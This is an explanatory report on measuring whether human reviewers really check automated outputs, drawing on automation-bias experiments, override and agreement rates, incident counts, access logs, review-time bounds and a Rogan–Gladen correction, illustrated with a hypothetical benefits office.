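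The extra time was probably a result of noticing the problem, since someone who sees a reading that doesn't fit will stop and think about it. Requiring reviewers to spend longer on each document therefore wouldn't necessarily make them notice more. The finding also limits what an auditor can learn from routine cases, because average pace on correct diagnoses didn't distinguish the people who would miss the wrong one.

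The researchers proposed that people who missed the error after a full check were "looking but not seeing", opening each reading out of routine without taking it in. The timings couldn't rule out discounting, in which people notice the contradiction but follow the aid anyway. The researchers designed the questions in the second experiment to tell these two explanations apart.

Of 88 new students, 11 accepted a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. Six had not opened everything they needed. The other five had opened it all, but four couldn't correctly report what was there. Three of these four said the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, as the wrong diagnosis implied, when it was much lower. The fifth student could report all the contradictory evidence but had accepted the diagnosis anyway and couldn't give a clear reason. Among the 77 who caught the error, only four failed to recall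 all the necessary readings they had opened.

This is good evidence that looking without seeing happens, but it comes from only four people. Some of them might have read the flow correctly, accepted the diagnosis and then remembered the value that fitted it. Reichenbach and colleagues describe the same 88 students in an earlier conference paper, so the two publications count as one experiment. Manzey and colleagues cite some independent support from an eye-tracking study in which professional pilots in a flight simulator looked at their flight system's mode indicator and still made an error about the mode.

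Incomplete checking was a better explanation in another experiment from the same laboratory. Of the sixteen students who met their first wrong diagnosis during the day, seven accepted it. Those seven had opened an average of 61.5 per cent of the readings needed for that fault, while the nine who caught it had opened all of them. It isn't clear why the main cause differed between such similar experiments, so an organisation can't assume it knows which cause applies to its own reviewers.

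### After a reviewer has seen the system fail

The experiment with 88 students also tested whether people check more once they have seen the aid make a mistake. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start. Everyone then received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one that ended the session.

Nine of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail accepted it, compared with two of the 44 who had seen it fail. The early failure also increased routine checking. In the groups that worked through 20 correct diagnoses, students who had seen an early failure opened 97.4 per cent of the necessary readings, while the others opened 92.0 per cent.

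The effect on checking lasted for the whole session, about two hours. Trust dropped sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but participants kept checking just as thoroughly after that. Asking reviewers in a survey how much they trust the software is therefore a poor substitute for counting what they open.

Among students who had never seen a failure, 6 of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones, and 3 of 22 did so after 20. The usual account of complacency, that a run of correct outputs makes people careless, predicts the opposite. But the difference is small enough to be chance, and a couple of hours is a short time to become complacent. Manzey and colleagues point out that in real work such effects usually develop over months and years. The experiment therefore neither supports nor refutes the idea that a reliable system gradually erodes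 checking.

In 2008, Bahner and colleagues published two experiments that used the same kind of life-support simulation. According to Manzey and colleagues, 21 per cent of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis in one and 75 per cent in the other. People who had seen the aid fail during training were more likely to check properly afterwards. Results varied so much between these similar studies from one research group that no single percentage from this literature can be assumed to apply to a hospital or a benefits office.

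The Berlin laboratory found that people checked slightly more when they were tired. It tested 32 engineering students in the simulator, once during the day and once at night after more than 20 hours awake. At night they opened 97 per cent of the necessary readings, compared with 92 per cent by day, and took about three seconds longer to decide. Only one of the 16 people who met the wrong diagnosis at night accepted it, compared with seven of the 16 who met it by day. They seem to have compensated for being tired by working harder, since they reported more effort and responded more slowly in a side task. These results don't fit well with the view that people miss most errors at the end of a shift. But a single night in a laboratory, with researchers watching and participants well aware that they were tired, is quite different from working night shifts throughout the year.

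### Reading the files behind a ranking

All the studies described so far involved alarms or fault diagnoses. *Check the box!* is closer to office work, because its participants used a dashboard that rated job applicants. The 93 participants, most of them psychology students, chose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, with up to ten minutes for each job. The researchers built three errors into each set of ratings. Two applicants had high ratings although they lacked an essential requirement, and one had a low rating because the software had failed to recognise an academic title. Nothing on the front page revealed these errors, so participants had to open an applicant's own pages to find them.

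Participants who opened more of the detailed pages tended to make better choices. The correlation between the number of detailed pages viewed and the number of suitable applicants chosen was 0.49 for the first job and 0.34 for the second. For time spent on those pages it was 0.43 and 0.28, and for clicks 0.40 and 0.28. These correlations are moderate. The largest corresponds to about a quarter of the variation between people, and the smallest to about 8 per cent. They don't prove that opening pages caused the better choices, since conscientious people might both read more and choose better. The correlations were weaker for the deepest level of the dashboard, which held transcripts of applicants' conversations with a chatbot.

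Participants' ratings of how well they had chosen were only weakly correlated with their use of the detailed pages (0.21 to 0.23), and were not significantly correlated with their use of each applicant's overview page. A reviewer's stated confidence in her decisions is therefore weak evidence that she checked the automated outputs.

The experiment also compared two ways of encouraging people to check. One group read that similar systems had made errors and that they should verify the ratings, and they checked more than the control group. Another group read that data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain their reasoning afterwards. They reported a stronger sense of responsibility but didn't check more. This is a single experiment with small groups, but an employer should probably not expect a reviewer to check more because her job description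 makes her "responsible for the final decision".

The researchers excluded four people who had worked unusually fast on both jobs, which makes the participants look more careful than they were. Excluding them may be reasonable in a psychology experiment, where such people might not be taking part seriously. In an audit it would be a serious error, because the fastest reviewers are the most likely to decide without checking.

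### From students to working reviewers

People in live queues probably check less than these students did. Most of the students in Berlin who had an aid were warned that it could fail, and the personnel experiment suggests that such a warning increases checking by itself. The spacecraft participants had also just been trained to diagnose faults by hand, knew that researchers were recording them, and had to keep checking for only a few hours. They could open each reading with one click on the same screen, while few reviewers can reach their source material that easily.

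The students also met errors far more often than many reviewers would. In one experiment, the spacecraft aid was wrong once in 19 diagnoses. If a benefits reviewer handles 90 flags a day and one flag in a thousand is wrong, she will meet a wrong one about every eleven working days. In the simulator, the warning light stayed red after a wrong repair, so participants learned of their mistake within minutes. The benefits reviewer may never learn of hers, because a claimant whose payment has stopped might appeal months later to a different department. Seeing a failure made the students more careful, so reviewers who rarely see one could easily become less careful than the students were.

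Other differences point the opposite way. A professional has more to lose from a mistake than a student who forfeits a few points and never meets the claimant. Experience can also help people notice relevant cues. Manzey and colleagues cite research on pilots in which experts paid more attention to these cues when something had failed, and people who paid more attention to them made more accurate decisions. An experienced caseworker might also reject some wrong flags without opening anything, which the students had little basis for doing.

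Even experts can be misled by wrong automated advice. In another study that Manzey and colleagues describe, pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft did better with an automated aid than without one when the aid was right, and worse when it was wrong. The harm was greater when the aid recommended an action as well as identifying the problem. An auditor can use the study to understand how wrong advice affects professional decisions, but not to learn how often the pilots verified the aid's output.

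In the chemical plant experiment, acting on a flag took only a couple of clicks, whereas in most jobs it starts a good deal of work. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made people too willing to act on good flags without checking. Looking at the heat image also removed all doubt, whereas a payslip may be illegible or out of date. Reviewers have less reason to check if checking often leaves them as unsure as before.

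The outputs in these tasks were a coloured light, a named fault or a score, which a person can take in at a glance. None were text or code written by a language model. A two-page summary of a medical record takes several minutes to read, and a reviewer who has read it closely may feel that she has checked it without opening the record. Finding out whether this lowers the verification rate would take a separate experiment.

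The findings about what changes checking seem more likely to carry over to workplaces than the rates of checking. Extra work probably reduces checking among busy nurses as well as students, and professionals probably learn something from seeing a system fail. The rates depend too heavily on the set-up to carry over as well. If the benefits office applied the 93.5 per cent rate from the spacecraft simulation to its 90 daily flags, it would estimate that its reviewer makes 84 checks a day, nine more than she has time to make.

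## Why ordinary records do not show whether reviewers check

In the Berlin simulations, researchers could count checks because the software recorded every reading a participant opened. An ordinary case file usually holds only the automated output, the reviewer's name and decision, and the date. An auditor with only these files must infer from the decisions whether reviewers checked the output, and most decisions would have been the same if they hadn't.

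### Two reviewers, nearly the same file

Suppose two reviewers in the hypothetical benefits office, Clara and David, each handle 1,000 flags, 20 of which are wrong. Clara checks 90 per cent of her flags and David checks 30 per cent. Both recognise 80 per cent of the wrong flags they check (d = 0.8) and reject 5 per cent of the wrong flags they do not check (u = 0.05). The other hypothetical examples in this section use the same d and u.

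Both reviewers suspend the payment on all 980 correct flags. Clara has read the payslips for most of them and David hasn't, but their entries are identical. Of the 20 wrong flags, Clara dismisses 14 or 15 on average and David 5 or 6, so their files differ by about nine decisions in a thousand.

If a reviewer approves every correct output whether or not she checks it, only her decisions on wrong outputs can provide information about her verification rate, v. She approves a wrong output with probability 1 − u − v(d − u). If the software made no errors for a year, nobody could tell from the year's decisions whether she had read every payslip or none.

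The auditor also doesn't know which outputs were wrong. When a reviewer catches an error, the file contains an override, but when she misses it, the wrong flag has the same approval as the correct ones. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms in which software had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10 per cent the patient received unnecessary drugs. Once accepted, a wrong diagnosis looks like any other in the patient's notes, and someone has to reread the tracing to discover the mistake.

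A sample of ordinary cases will contain few errors, so re-examining it gives only a rough estimate of how often reviewers catch them. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives the example of 100 items, of which 95 are routine, 3 are borderline and 2 are defective. Missing one of the two defects changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Planting errors avoids this problem because the auditor decides how many to include.

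### What the override rate measures

Most organisations already record how often reviewers change or reject an output. In *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, Ahn (2026) recommends monitoring these rates but cautions that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight. Others often go further and advise treating an override rate near zero as proof of rubber-stamping.

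If reviewers never reject correct outputs, every override is a caught error, and:

override rate = e[vd + (1 − v)u]

The output error rate, e, multiplies all the other factors, so a low override rate can mean either that reviewers catch few errors or that the outputs contain few errors. The table gives hypothetical results for 10,000 outputs.

| Verification rate | Output error rate | Wrong outputs | Override rate | Escaped errors |
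|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 200 | 0.10% | 190 |
| 30% | 2% | 200 | 0.55% | 145 |
| 90% | 2% | 200 | 1.45% | 55 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 50 | 0.36% | 14 |
| 100% | 0.1% | 10 | 0.08% | 2 |

A reviewer who checks 30 per cent of the worse system's outputs overrides 0.55 per cent of all its outputs, while one who checks 90 per cent of outputs from a system with a quarter of the errors overrides 0.36 per cent. A manager who ranked them by override rate would prefer the first, even though that reviewer lets through ten times as many errors. The top and bottom rows are a counterexample to the advice about rubber-stamping, because the reviewer who checks everything overrides slightly less often than the one who checks nothing.

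Trends in override rates can mislead in the same way. If a supplier improves its software so that the error rate falls from 2 to 0.5 per cent, the override rate of a reviewer who still checks 90 per cent of outputs will fall from 1.45 to 0.36 per cent. Her manager might reasonably suspect that she has stopped paying attention.

The override rate is more useful to an auditor who has measured e independently. Rearranging the formula gives:

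v = (override rate ÷ e − u) ÷ (d − u)

With an override rate of 0.55 per cent and an error rate of 2 per cent, v is 30 per cent. If the auditor instead believed the error rate was 1 per cent, the same override rate would give a v of 67 per cent. A supplier's accuracy figure from another organisation is therefore too rough for this calculation.

A low override rate can show that review is failing when the error rate is also known. If an independent study finds that 10 per cent of an office's flags are wrong and the reviewers override 0.2 per cent of all flags, they are catching at most one wrong flag in fifty. Even then, they could be checking the flags but failing to spot the errors.

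Comparing reviewers who work from the same queue is also fairer than comparing offices. If the software assigns flags to Clara and David at random, both should receive about the same share of wrong ones. At 90 flags a day and an error rate of 2 per cent, each would see about 36 wrong flags in twenty working days. Clara would override about 26 of them and David about 10, a large enough difference to investigate. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, they would average only 1.3 and 0.5 overrides, so a month's figures would be useless.

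All this assumes that every override is correct. Suppose David also dismisses 1 per cent of correct flags through haste or a misreading of the summary. With an error rate of 2 per cent, that adds 0.98 percentage points to his override rate and brings it to 1.53 per cent, just above Clara's 1.45. If managers set a minimum override rate, reviewers can meet it by rejecting flags they haven't checked. In the benefits office, that would let overpayments continue while the override rate made reviewers appear to be using independent judgement.

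### Agreement rates

The agreement rate is 100 per cent minus the override rate, so it has the same faults, but it looks more reassuring. The reviewers with override rates of 0.55 and 0.36 per cent agree with their systems 99.45 and 99.64 per cent of the time, and a board seeing either figure might conclude that the software and the reviewers confirm each other.

Statisticians often correct agreement for chance with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides the result by one minus the expected agreement. In another of Jarmak's examples, two graders both pass 85 items out of 100, both fail 5 and disagree on 10. They agree on 90 per cent of items, but two graders who each passed 90 per cent at random would agree on 82 per cent, so kappa is only about 0.44. If both graders pass everything, observed and expected agreement are both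 100 per cent, so the formula divides zero by zero and kappa is undefined.

Kappa can be even more misleading as a measure of agreement between a reviewer and the software. On the hypothetical ordinary day, the software flags 90 claims and leaves 1,410 unflagged. If a reviewer suspends all 90 without opening a payslip and the office pays the rest unread, every decision matches the software's output and kappa is 1, the highest possible score. Kappa corrects only for agreement expected by chance, so it doesn't discount agreement that comes from copying the software.

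Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026) give better advice in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. They recommend auditing a sample of the agreements for rubber-stamping and asking reviewers for reasons when they agree as well as when they disagree. A written reason is stronger evidence of checking when it includes a fact found only in the source material. For example, "Declared income below payroll income" repeats what is on the reviewer's screen, whereas "March payslip shows regular overtime, no back pay" contains something she could hardly have known without opening the payslip. An auditor could count the approvals that include such a fact, although reviewers may soon learn to copy a stock sentence, and some who do check will write very little.

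### When the output becomes the accepted answer

Automation bias also distorts the standard an organisation uses to judge its software. Many organisations have no separate record of the correct answers, so they compare each output with the final decision. If the reviewer approved a wrong flag, the comparison counts it as correct. The measured error rate is then the override rate, so software that is wrong 2 per cent of the time appears to be wrong 0.55 per cent of the time when reviewers check 30 per cent of its outputs.

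When reviewers check less, the software looks better because they catch fewer of its errors. A manager who sees this apparent improvement may assign each reviewer more cases, which leaves less time for checking and makes the software look better still.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested what happens when reviewers believe an error rate that is too low. They reviewed drafted briefs and could look up the lines behind the numbers. When they heard that 3 per cent of drafts were wrong, although the true rate was 30 per cent, 29 of 40 reviews included no lookup, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5 per cent of briefs. When they heard the true rate, all 40 reviews included a lookup and no wrong figure reached the client. An office could get the same underestimate from its own override records, because if reviewers caught one error in ten, a 30 per cent error rate would look like 3 per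 cent. With d and u as before, that happens when reviewers check about 7 per cent of outputs.

The reviewers in that experiment appear to have been language models following written prompts, so its percentages shouldn't be applied to people. Across the experiment's three groups, reviewers corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where they looked up a line exposing it, and all 16 missed errors came from reviews where they never looked at such a line. By contrast, several of the Berlin students had opened everything and still accepted the wrong diagnosis.

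### A second reviewer who sees the same screen

A colleague can review a sample of the approvals again, but if she sees the software's score and the first reviewer's decision, she has two reasons to agree before she begins.

*Automation*, a report to NASA by Skitka, describes an experiment that tested whether a second person helps. On a simulated flight task, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. An automated aid told them when to respond to gauges and map positions, but it issued six wrong instructions and failed to announce six events. All the participants had heard that the aid could err and that the gauges and map were always right. On average, they followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions and missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events, and pairs did no better than individuals. The second person also had multiplication problems to solve, so the experiment did not test a colleague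 whose only job is to review, though few offices employ one.

The experiment also tested two measures that organisations cite as proof of checking. Some participants learned in training that they must verify every instruction, and half saw the word "Verify" next to each one. Neither measure significantly reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed. Participants whose training described the two kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but this training made no difference to missed events. A written policy that reviewers verify everything, or a reminder on their screens, is therefore weak evidence that they do.

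A contaminated second review also gives the auditor a wrong estimate of how many errors remain. In the hypothetical set with 145 escaped errors, reviewers approved 9,945 outputs, so about 1.5 per cent of the approvals are wrong. Suppose a second reviewer with the same habits as the first reviews all the approved outputs and catches the same share of errors, 27.5 per cent. She finds about 40, and the office reports a remaining error rate of 0.4 per cent. The estimate could be even further off, because the errors that escaped the first review may be harder to notice.

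The second reviewer should work out her own answer from the source material and record it before she sees the output or the earlier decision. *DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes a document evaluation system that uses this order in ordinary reviews. After reviewers complete their own evaluation, the system shows both results side by side with the differences marked. It also supplies excerpts from the document so that reviewers can test a claim without repeating the whole evaluation. But the software chooses the excerpts, so a reviewer who reads only the February payslip it selected won't find the back pay in March.

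Independent reviews take longer, so an office might reserve them for a random sample. They give the office a better estimate of e to use in the override formula, although two people can misread the same illegible payslip in the same way. They don't show directly whether the first reviewer opened anything.

### Asking reviewers whether they checked

Reviewers know their own habits better than anyone else does, but they can still be wrong about whether they checked an output. A person can sincerely remember seeing evidence that was never there.

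In *Automation bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated flights that gave them opportunities to make omission and commission errors. When the pilots described their decisions afterwards, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. Mosier's *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (2009) describes this "phantom memory" in more detail. Pilots who had shut down an engine justified the shutdown by recalling several indicators that confirmed a fire, none of which had been present. Mosier also reports phantom memory in a second study, from 2001. She attributes it to experience, which can lead a pilot to see what he expects, so expert reviewers may make this mistake too.

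A benefits reviewer who has seen hundreds of payslips with undeclared wages could similarly "remember" one in a case where she read only the summary. The study shows that a detailed and confident account of the evidence doesn't prove that anyone looked at it. It doesn't show how much people overstate their checking, because the pilots were describing particular decisions, not estimating how often they checked.

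Reviewers' opinions of the software are also unreliable evidence of whether they check it. In an earlier experiment in Skitka's report, participants thought that about 82 per cent of the aid's instructions were correct, when 94 per cent were. They underestimated its accuracy but still followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. A reviewer who tells an auditor that she is sceptical of the software may mean it and still approve the software's errors.

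Some evidence is more favourable to self-report. Mosier and colleagues found, in a later analysis, that pilots who reported feeling accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors. But making pilots accountable in the experiment had no significant effect, so those who reported feeling accountable may have been the more careful pilots. In the spacecraft simulation, nearly all the students who had caught the wrong diagnosis could recall what they had opened when researchers asked them straight afterwards.

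It probably matters a great deal when reviewers are asked about their checking and what they are asked. Two minutes after a decision, it is useful to ask, "Which payslips did you open for this claim, and what did the March one show?" An annual survey that asks "Do you normally check the source documents?" mostly measures what reviewers think they are supposed to do. An auditor who wants to use surveys should first compare some of the answers with access records.

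### Incidents and quiet periods

Incident records include only the errors that somebody found, so they are less objective than they seem. An escaped error becomes an incident only after a claimant appeals, a colleague notices or an accountant reconciles the figures. In *Counting the Bandages*, overrating the drafts saved 21 minutes of checking on each one and, by the experiment's own figures, caused 135 minutes of work later. A manager would see the time saved immediately but would see the extra work only later, if at all.

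Suppose the hypothetical office processes 10,000 outputs a quarter with a 2 per cent error rate, and each escaped error has a 4 per cent chance of coming to light in each of five quarters, starting with the one in which it occurs. With a verification rate of 90 per cent, 55 errors escape each quarter and the office records about 11 incidents. If the verification rate drops to 30 per cent, 145 errors escape each quarter, but the office records only about 15 incidents in the first quarter after the drop, a rise that could easily be chance. The count takes another year to reach 29. If better software had cut the error rate to 0.5 per cent at the same time, incidents would have settled at about 7 a quarter, fewer than before the drop, even though reviewers were checking a third as often.

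*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes measurements for companies that use AI in their own research, suggests recording more about each defect. A company would note whether a person had reviewed the output, what kind of review it was, and whether the defect was found during review, afterwards but before use, or only in use. This improves on a bare count because it separates errors that review caught from errors it missed. The share caught in review will still look too high if many missed errors are never found. With a verification rate of 30 per cent, the reviewers in the hypothetical office catch 55 of 200 errors, or 27.5 per cent. Only 29 of the other 145 are ever found, so the records show 55 of 84 known errors caught in review, or 65 per cent.

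A long period without incidents is weaker evidence of checking than it seems. *Counting the Bandages* calculates that 140 clean briefs put the error rate below 2.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, and describes even that limit as optimistic because the briefs came from only 20 sets of material. The limit applies to errors and is compatible with many verification rates.

Suppose an auditor re-examines 140 outputs, again with an error rate of 0.5 per cent, and finds no errors that the reviewers missed. The chance of this result is 51 per cent if the reviewers checked nothing and 82 per cent if they checked 90 per cent of the outputs. A manager who had thought these two cases equally likely should now put the chance that her reviewers check 90 per cent at 62 per cent. If nobody re-examines the outputs and only a fifth of missed errors ever surface, 140 outputs without an incident should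 raise her estimate from 50 to only 52 per cent.

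## Estimating checks from access logs and review times

In the hypothetical benefits office, the case file contains only the reviewer's decision, but the document store that holds the payslips can record who opened them and when. An auditor can join the two sets of records to estimate how often reviewers check flags, whether the flags are correct or wrong. However, the log does not show whether a reviewer examined the payslips she opened, which a check also requires.

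### From log entries to a classification

The estimate starts with a list of the items needed to check each type of case. For a payroll mismatch, these are the three months' payslips. The list should name pages as well as files, because someone who reads only the first page of a payslip will miss a back-pay line on the second.

Next, the office has to make sure that its software records the right events. Very little may be enough. Chen, Hribar and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record note review in an outpatient specialty clinic*, counted the earlier notes that eye doctors and their staff opened around 9,775 clinic visits. Each log entry for an opened note held a user ID, a note ID and a time. An audit of a review queue needs somewhat more:

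- the times when the flag appeared and when the reviewer pressed a decision button
- the times when each document opened and closed, and the pages the reviewer scrolled to
- identifiers for the case, the document and the reviewer, with no shared logins
- whether a person or the software opened the document

The two systems' clocks also have to agree. If the document store's clock runs two minutes fast, a payslip that the reviewer opened just before deciding will appear to have been opened after the decision.

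Some software vendors sell ready-made measures of activity instead of these raw events. Rule, Melnick and Apathy (2022), in *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records*, found 102 studies based on health-record logs, 40 of which used measures calculated by a vendor. A 2022 correction to that review gives the rule used by one vendor, Cerner, which counts a minute as active if it includes more than 15 keystrokes, 3 mouse clicks or 1,700 pixels of mouse movement. It also counts periods when logged events are less than 45 seconds apart. The auditor should ask for the raw events, because this rule could count a reviewer as inactive while they study a dense payslip for two minutes without touching the mouse, or as active while they scroll straight past everything.

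The third step is to match openings to decisions. Chen and colleagues used a wide window, from three days before each visit to three days after the visit closed in the record, to capture as much chart reading as possible. An audit has to discard openings after the first decision. The start of the window is harder to set, because a reviewer may open the payslips for ten claims at once and then work through the ten flags. The office should ask reviewers how they work before choosing a start, and calculate the result with two or three windows to see how much the choice changes it.

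Reviewers sometimes open documents inside the window for reasons unrelated to the decision. *Writing Practices Associated With Electronic Progress Notes* counted how often hospital staff viewed a note in the 12 hours after its author signed it. It left out views by doctors on the patient's own team, on the assumption that these doctors were writing notes. A benefits auditor might similarly leave out times when a reviewer opened a payslip while uploading new scans.

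The last step is to classify each case. The table shows the hypothetical log for one payroll flag.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:02:10 | Flag appears on the reviewer's screen |
| 10:03:05 | Reviewer opens the February payslip (one page) |
| 10:03:40 | Reviewer opens the March payslip, page 1 of 2 |
| 10:04:20 | Reviewer suspends the payment |
| 12:15:00 | Reviewer opens the April payslip |

This case is partly checked, because the reviewer opened the February payslip and half of the March one before her decision but opened the April payslip two hours after it. A case is checked if the reviewer opened every necessary page before deciding, and unchecked if she opened none. A case also counts as checked if she dismissed the flag after opening a page that clearly contradicts it, since that page alone is enough to dismiss it. For example, if she had opened only the second page of the March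 payslip and then dismissed the flag, the auditor should read that page and count the case as checked if it shows the back pay.

The checked cases give q, the log's first estimate of the verification rate. Adding the partly checked cases gives the looser any-source figure.

Logs also contain documents that a reviewer opened by mistake or passed through on the way to another. In *Physicians’ use of a digital tool with information views*, Emén, Torsvik and colleagues (2026) logged 29 doctors as they worked through three long patient records. To find out where the doctors turned first, the researchers ignored any screen open for less than five seconds. A benefits office could use a similar cut-off, but it should time its own fastest readers before setting one.

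### What review times can prove

Some offices have no document log but record how long each review lasts. These times can rule out a check but can't confirm one.

Suppose, hypothetically, that nobody could check a payroll flag in less than 90 seconds, because it takes that long to log in, find the claimant and load the scans. If F is the share of reviews that end sooner, none of those reviews can include a check, so:

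v ≤ 1 − F

If 70 per cent of reviews end within 90 seconds, the verification rate v is at most 30 per cent. It could be as low as zero, because reviewers may have spent the longer reviews doing something other than checking.

The minimum must be the shortest time in which anyone could do the check. An auditor can find it by asking the quickest reviewer to check several simple cases whose answers she already knows, and taking her fastest time. The average time, six minutes in the benefits office, is too high. If 88 per cent of reviews were shorter than that, the auditor would conclude that v was at most 12 per cent, although many reviews of three or four minutes could include a full check. Dismissals need a separate, lower minimum, because one payslip can be enough to reject a flag.

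The bound also fails if reviewers read before the clock starts. Someone who opens the payslips for 50 claims and then presses 50 buttons in a minute will have 50 reviews of about a second each, and she may have checked every claim. The auditor can avoid this problem by using total working time. If reviewers spend an average of m seconds per decision, including all their reading, and a check takes at least t seconds, the time they spend on checks can't exceed the time they worked. For n decisions, n × v × t is at most n × m, so:

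v ≤ m ÷ t

In 2023, ProPublica reported review times from Cigna, a large American health insurer, where an algorithm flagged claims in which the treatment did not match the diagnosis and doctors signed the denials. The doctors denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. If we assume for illustration that opening and reading a patient's file takes at least 30 seconds, they could have read at most 12,000 files in that time, which would put the verification rate no higher than 4 per cent.

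That calculation assumes that the 1.2 seconds covers all the doctors' work on a claim. A second calculation avoids this assumption. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. Even if she had worked on nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, she would have had less than ten seconds for each claim. With the same 30-second minimum, she could have checked at most 32 per cent of them.

Cigna's figures measure speed and approval. They set an upper limit on the verification rate only when combined with a minimum time for each check. The direct evidence about checking came from former employees, who told ProPublica that the doctors signed denials in batches without seeing patient records. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. The count covers only denials because it is unclear how many claims the same system approved.

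A company's own time targets may be longer than the minimum time a check needs. According to a later report republished by PNHP, an American doctors' organisation, Cigna's dashboards in early 2022 listed a "handle time" of four minutes for a prior authorisation, which is an advance request for an expensive treatment. Using four minutes as the minimum would lower the first bound from 4 to 0.5 per cent. But that handle time was for a different and probably more complicated kind of case, and nothing suggests that it was the fastest possible time.

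### Errors in the log

A document log can count too many checks or too few. Software that opens documents automatically distorts the count most. If an update to the benefits office's system displayed the March payslip beside every flag, the log would show an opening in every case, so every case would count as checked even though the reviewers had not changed their habits. The log should mark automatic openings, and the auditor should ignore them until the reviewer scrolls or clicks in the document.

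Reviewers also open documents without reading them. A payslip may sit behind another window, or the telephone may ring as soon as it opens. Emén and colleagues caution that their times measure only how long a screen stayed open, regardless of whether the doctor was reading, writing or thinking. Recording which window is in front removes some of these errors. A reviewer who looks at the right line without taking it in has still checked, and her mistake lowers d instead.

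Other errors make the count too low. A reviewer may print the payslips, telephone the employer or look up the claimant in the payroll system, and the document store will have no record of it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their log left out imaging systems outside the main record. They also say it may not have fully captured summary screens, where doctors can see information without opening a note. The auditor should list every place where reviewers can find the necessary facts and log as many of them as possible.

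Sometimes someone other than the reviewer opens the documents. In the eye clinics, technicians and other staff usually read the chart and started the visit note, which the doctor then edited. Staff alone opened 38.9 per cent of the notes that anyone opened, and doctors alone opened 20.1 per cent. If a colleague reads the payslips and briefs the benefits reviewer, the log will correctly show that the reviewer opened nothing. An auditor should report such cases separately, because someone has examined the source but the reviewer has only a summary of it.

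If the reviewer opened the same March payslip last week for another flag on the same claim, and nobody has replaced the scan since, the auditor can reasonably count it as opened. But a correct dismissal that rests only on her memory of an earlier case counts toward the unaided catch rate, u.

When a reviewer has several cases open at once and the log records times but not case numbers, an auditor can't tell which of two open flags a payslip belongs to. Recording case numbers solves this, but the review times still overlap. If two flags are both open from 10.00 to 10.08, the reviewer has done eight minutes of work, but an auditor who adds up the review times will get sixteen. That would make m too large and the limit on v too loose.

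### Validating the log and correcting the rate

Clicks and page times, such as those that Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) recorded in *Check the box!*, are signs of a check, but an auditor has to find out how reliable they are in a particular office. *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care* calls time-and-motion studies, in which an observer records people at work, the gold standard for validating logs. In *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool*, observers recorded 101 patient encounters with nine primary-care doctors at three clinics, and the researchers used the observed times to refine the algorithms that reconstructed the same events from the log. They validated the steps of a visit rather than whether a doctor examined a document, so an audit of checking needs a more detailed record.

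In the benefits office, an observer could sit beside reviewers for a random sample of cases and note whether they looked at each necessary page before deciding. The observer shouldn't know how the cases were classified from the log. An eye tracker, a camera system that estimates where a person is looking, can show whether the reviewer's gaze reached the earnings lines or stayed on the total at the top. It can't show whether she understood those lines. An observer is still useful because a tracker aimed at a screen will miss a payslip on paper.

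The comparison between observer and log gives two numbers:

- Sensitivity (Se) is the share of cases that the reviewer really checked in which the log also has a full check.
- Specificity (Sp) is the share of cases that she did not fully check in which the log also has no full check.

Partly checked cases count as not checked here. Printed documents and telephone calls lower sensitivity, while automatic openings and unread documents lower specificity.

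Suppose the observer watches 200 cases. Reviewers fully check 100 of them, and the log has 95 of those right. They don't fully check the other 100, and the log has 70 of those right. Se is then 0.95 and Sp is 0.70. Across all the cases in the audit, the log's figure q consists of real checks that it records and cases that it wrongly counts as checked:

q = v × Se + (1 − v)(1 − Sp)

Solving this for v gives the correction:

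v = (q + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

If the log classifies 60 per cent of all cases as checked, q is 0.60 and v is 0.30 ÷ 0.65, or about 0.46. The table shows this hypothetical result for 1,000 cases.

| | Log: checked | Log: not checked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really checked | 439 | 23 | 462 |
| Not really checked | 161 | 377 | 538 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The uncorrected log overstates the rate of checking by 14 percentage points because it includes 161 checks that didn't happen and omits only 23 that did. Epidemiologists call the correction formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

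Reviewers checked half of the 200 observed cases, but that rate is probably higher than usual because they were being watched. The correction takes only Se and Sp from this sample, and these should change less under observation. They may still change, because a reviewer who opens a payslip in front of an observer is more likely to read it, which makes the log look more specific than it normally is. If the ordinary Sp were 0.60, the same q of 0.60 would give a v of only 36 per cent. An auditor should report v for a range of plausible Se and Sp values, and might use screen recordings instead of an observer.

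Sensitivity and specificity can also differ between teams. Suppose a second team checks just as often, 46 per cent of the time, but prints many of its payslips, so its Se is only 0.60. The log would classify 44 per cent of its cases as checked. Correcting that figure with the first team's Se of 0.95 gives a v of 21 per cent, and a manager would wrongly conclude that the second team checks less than half as often. Sensitivity and specificity can also differ between suspensions and dismissals, or change when the software changes, so each team, type of decision and software version needs its own validation.

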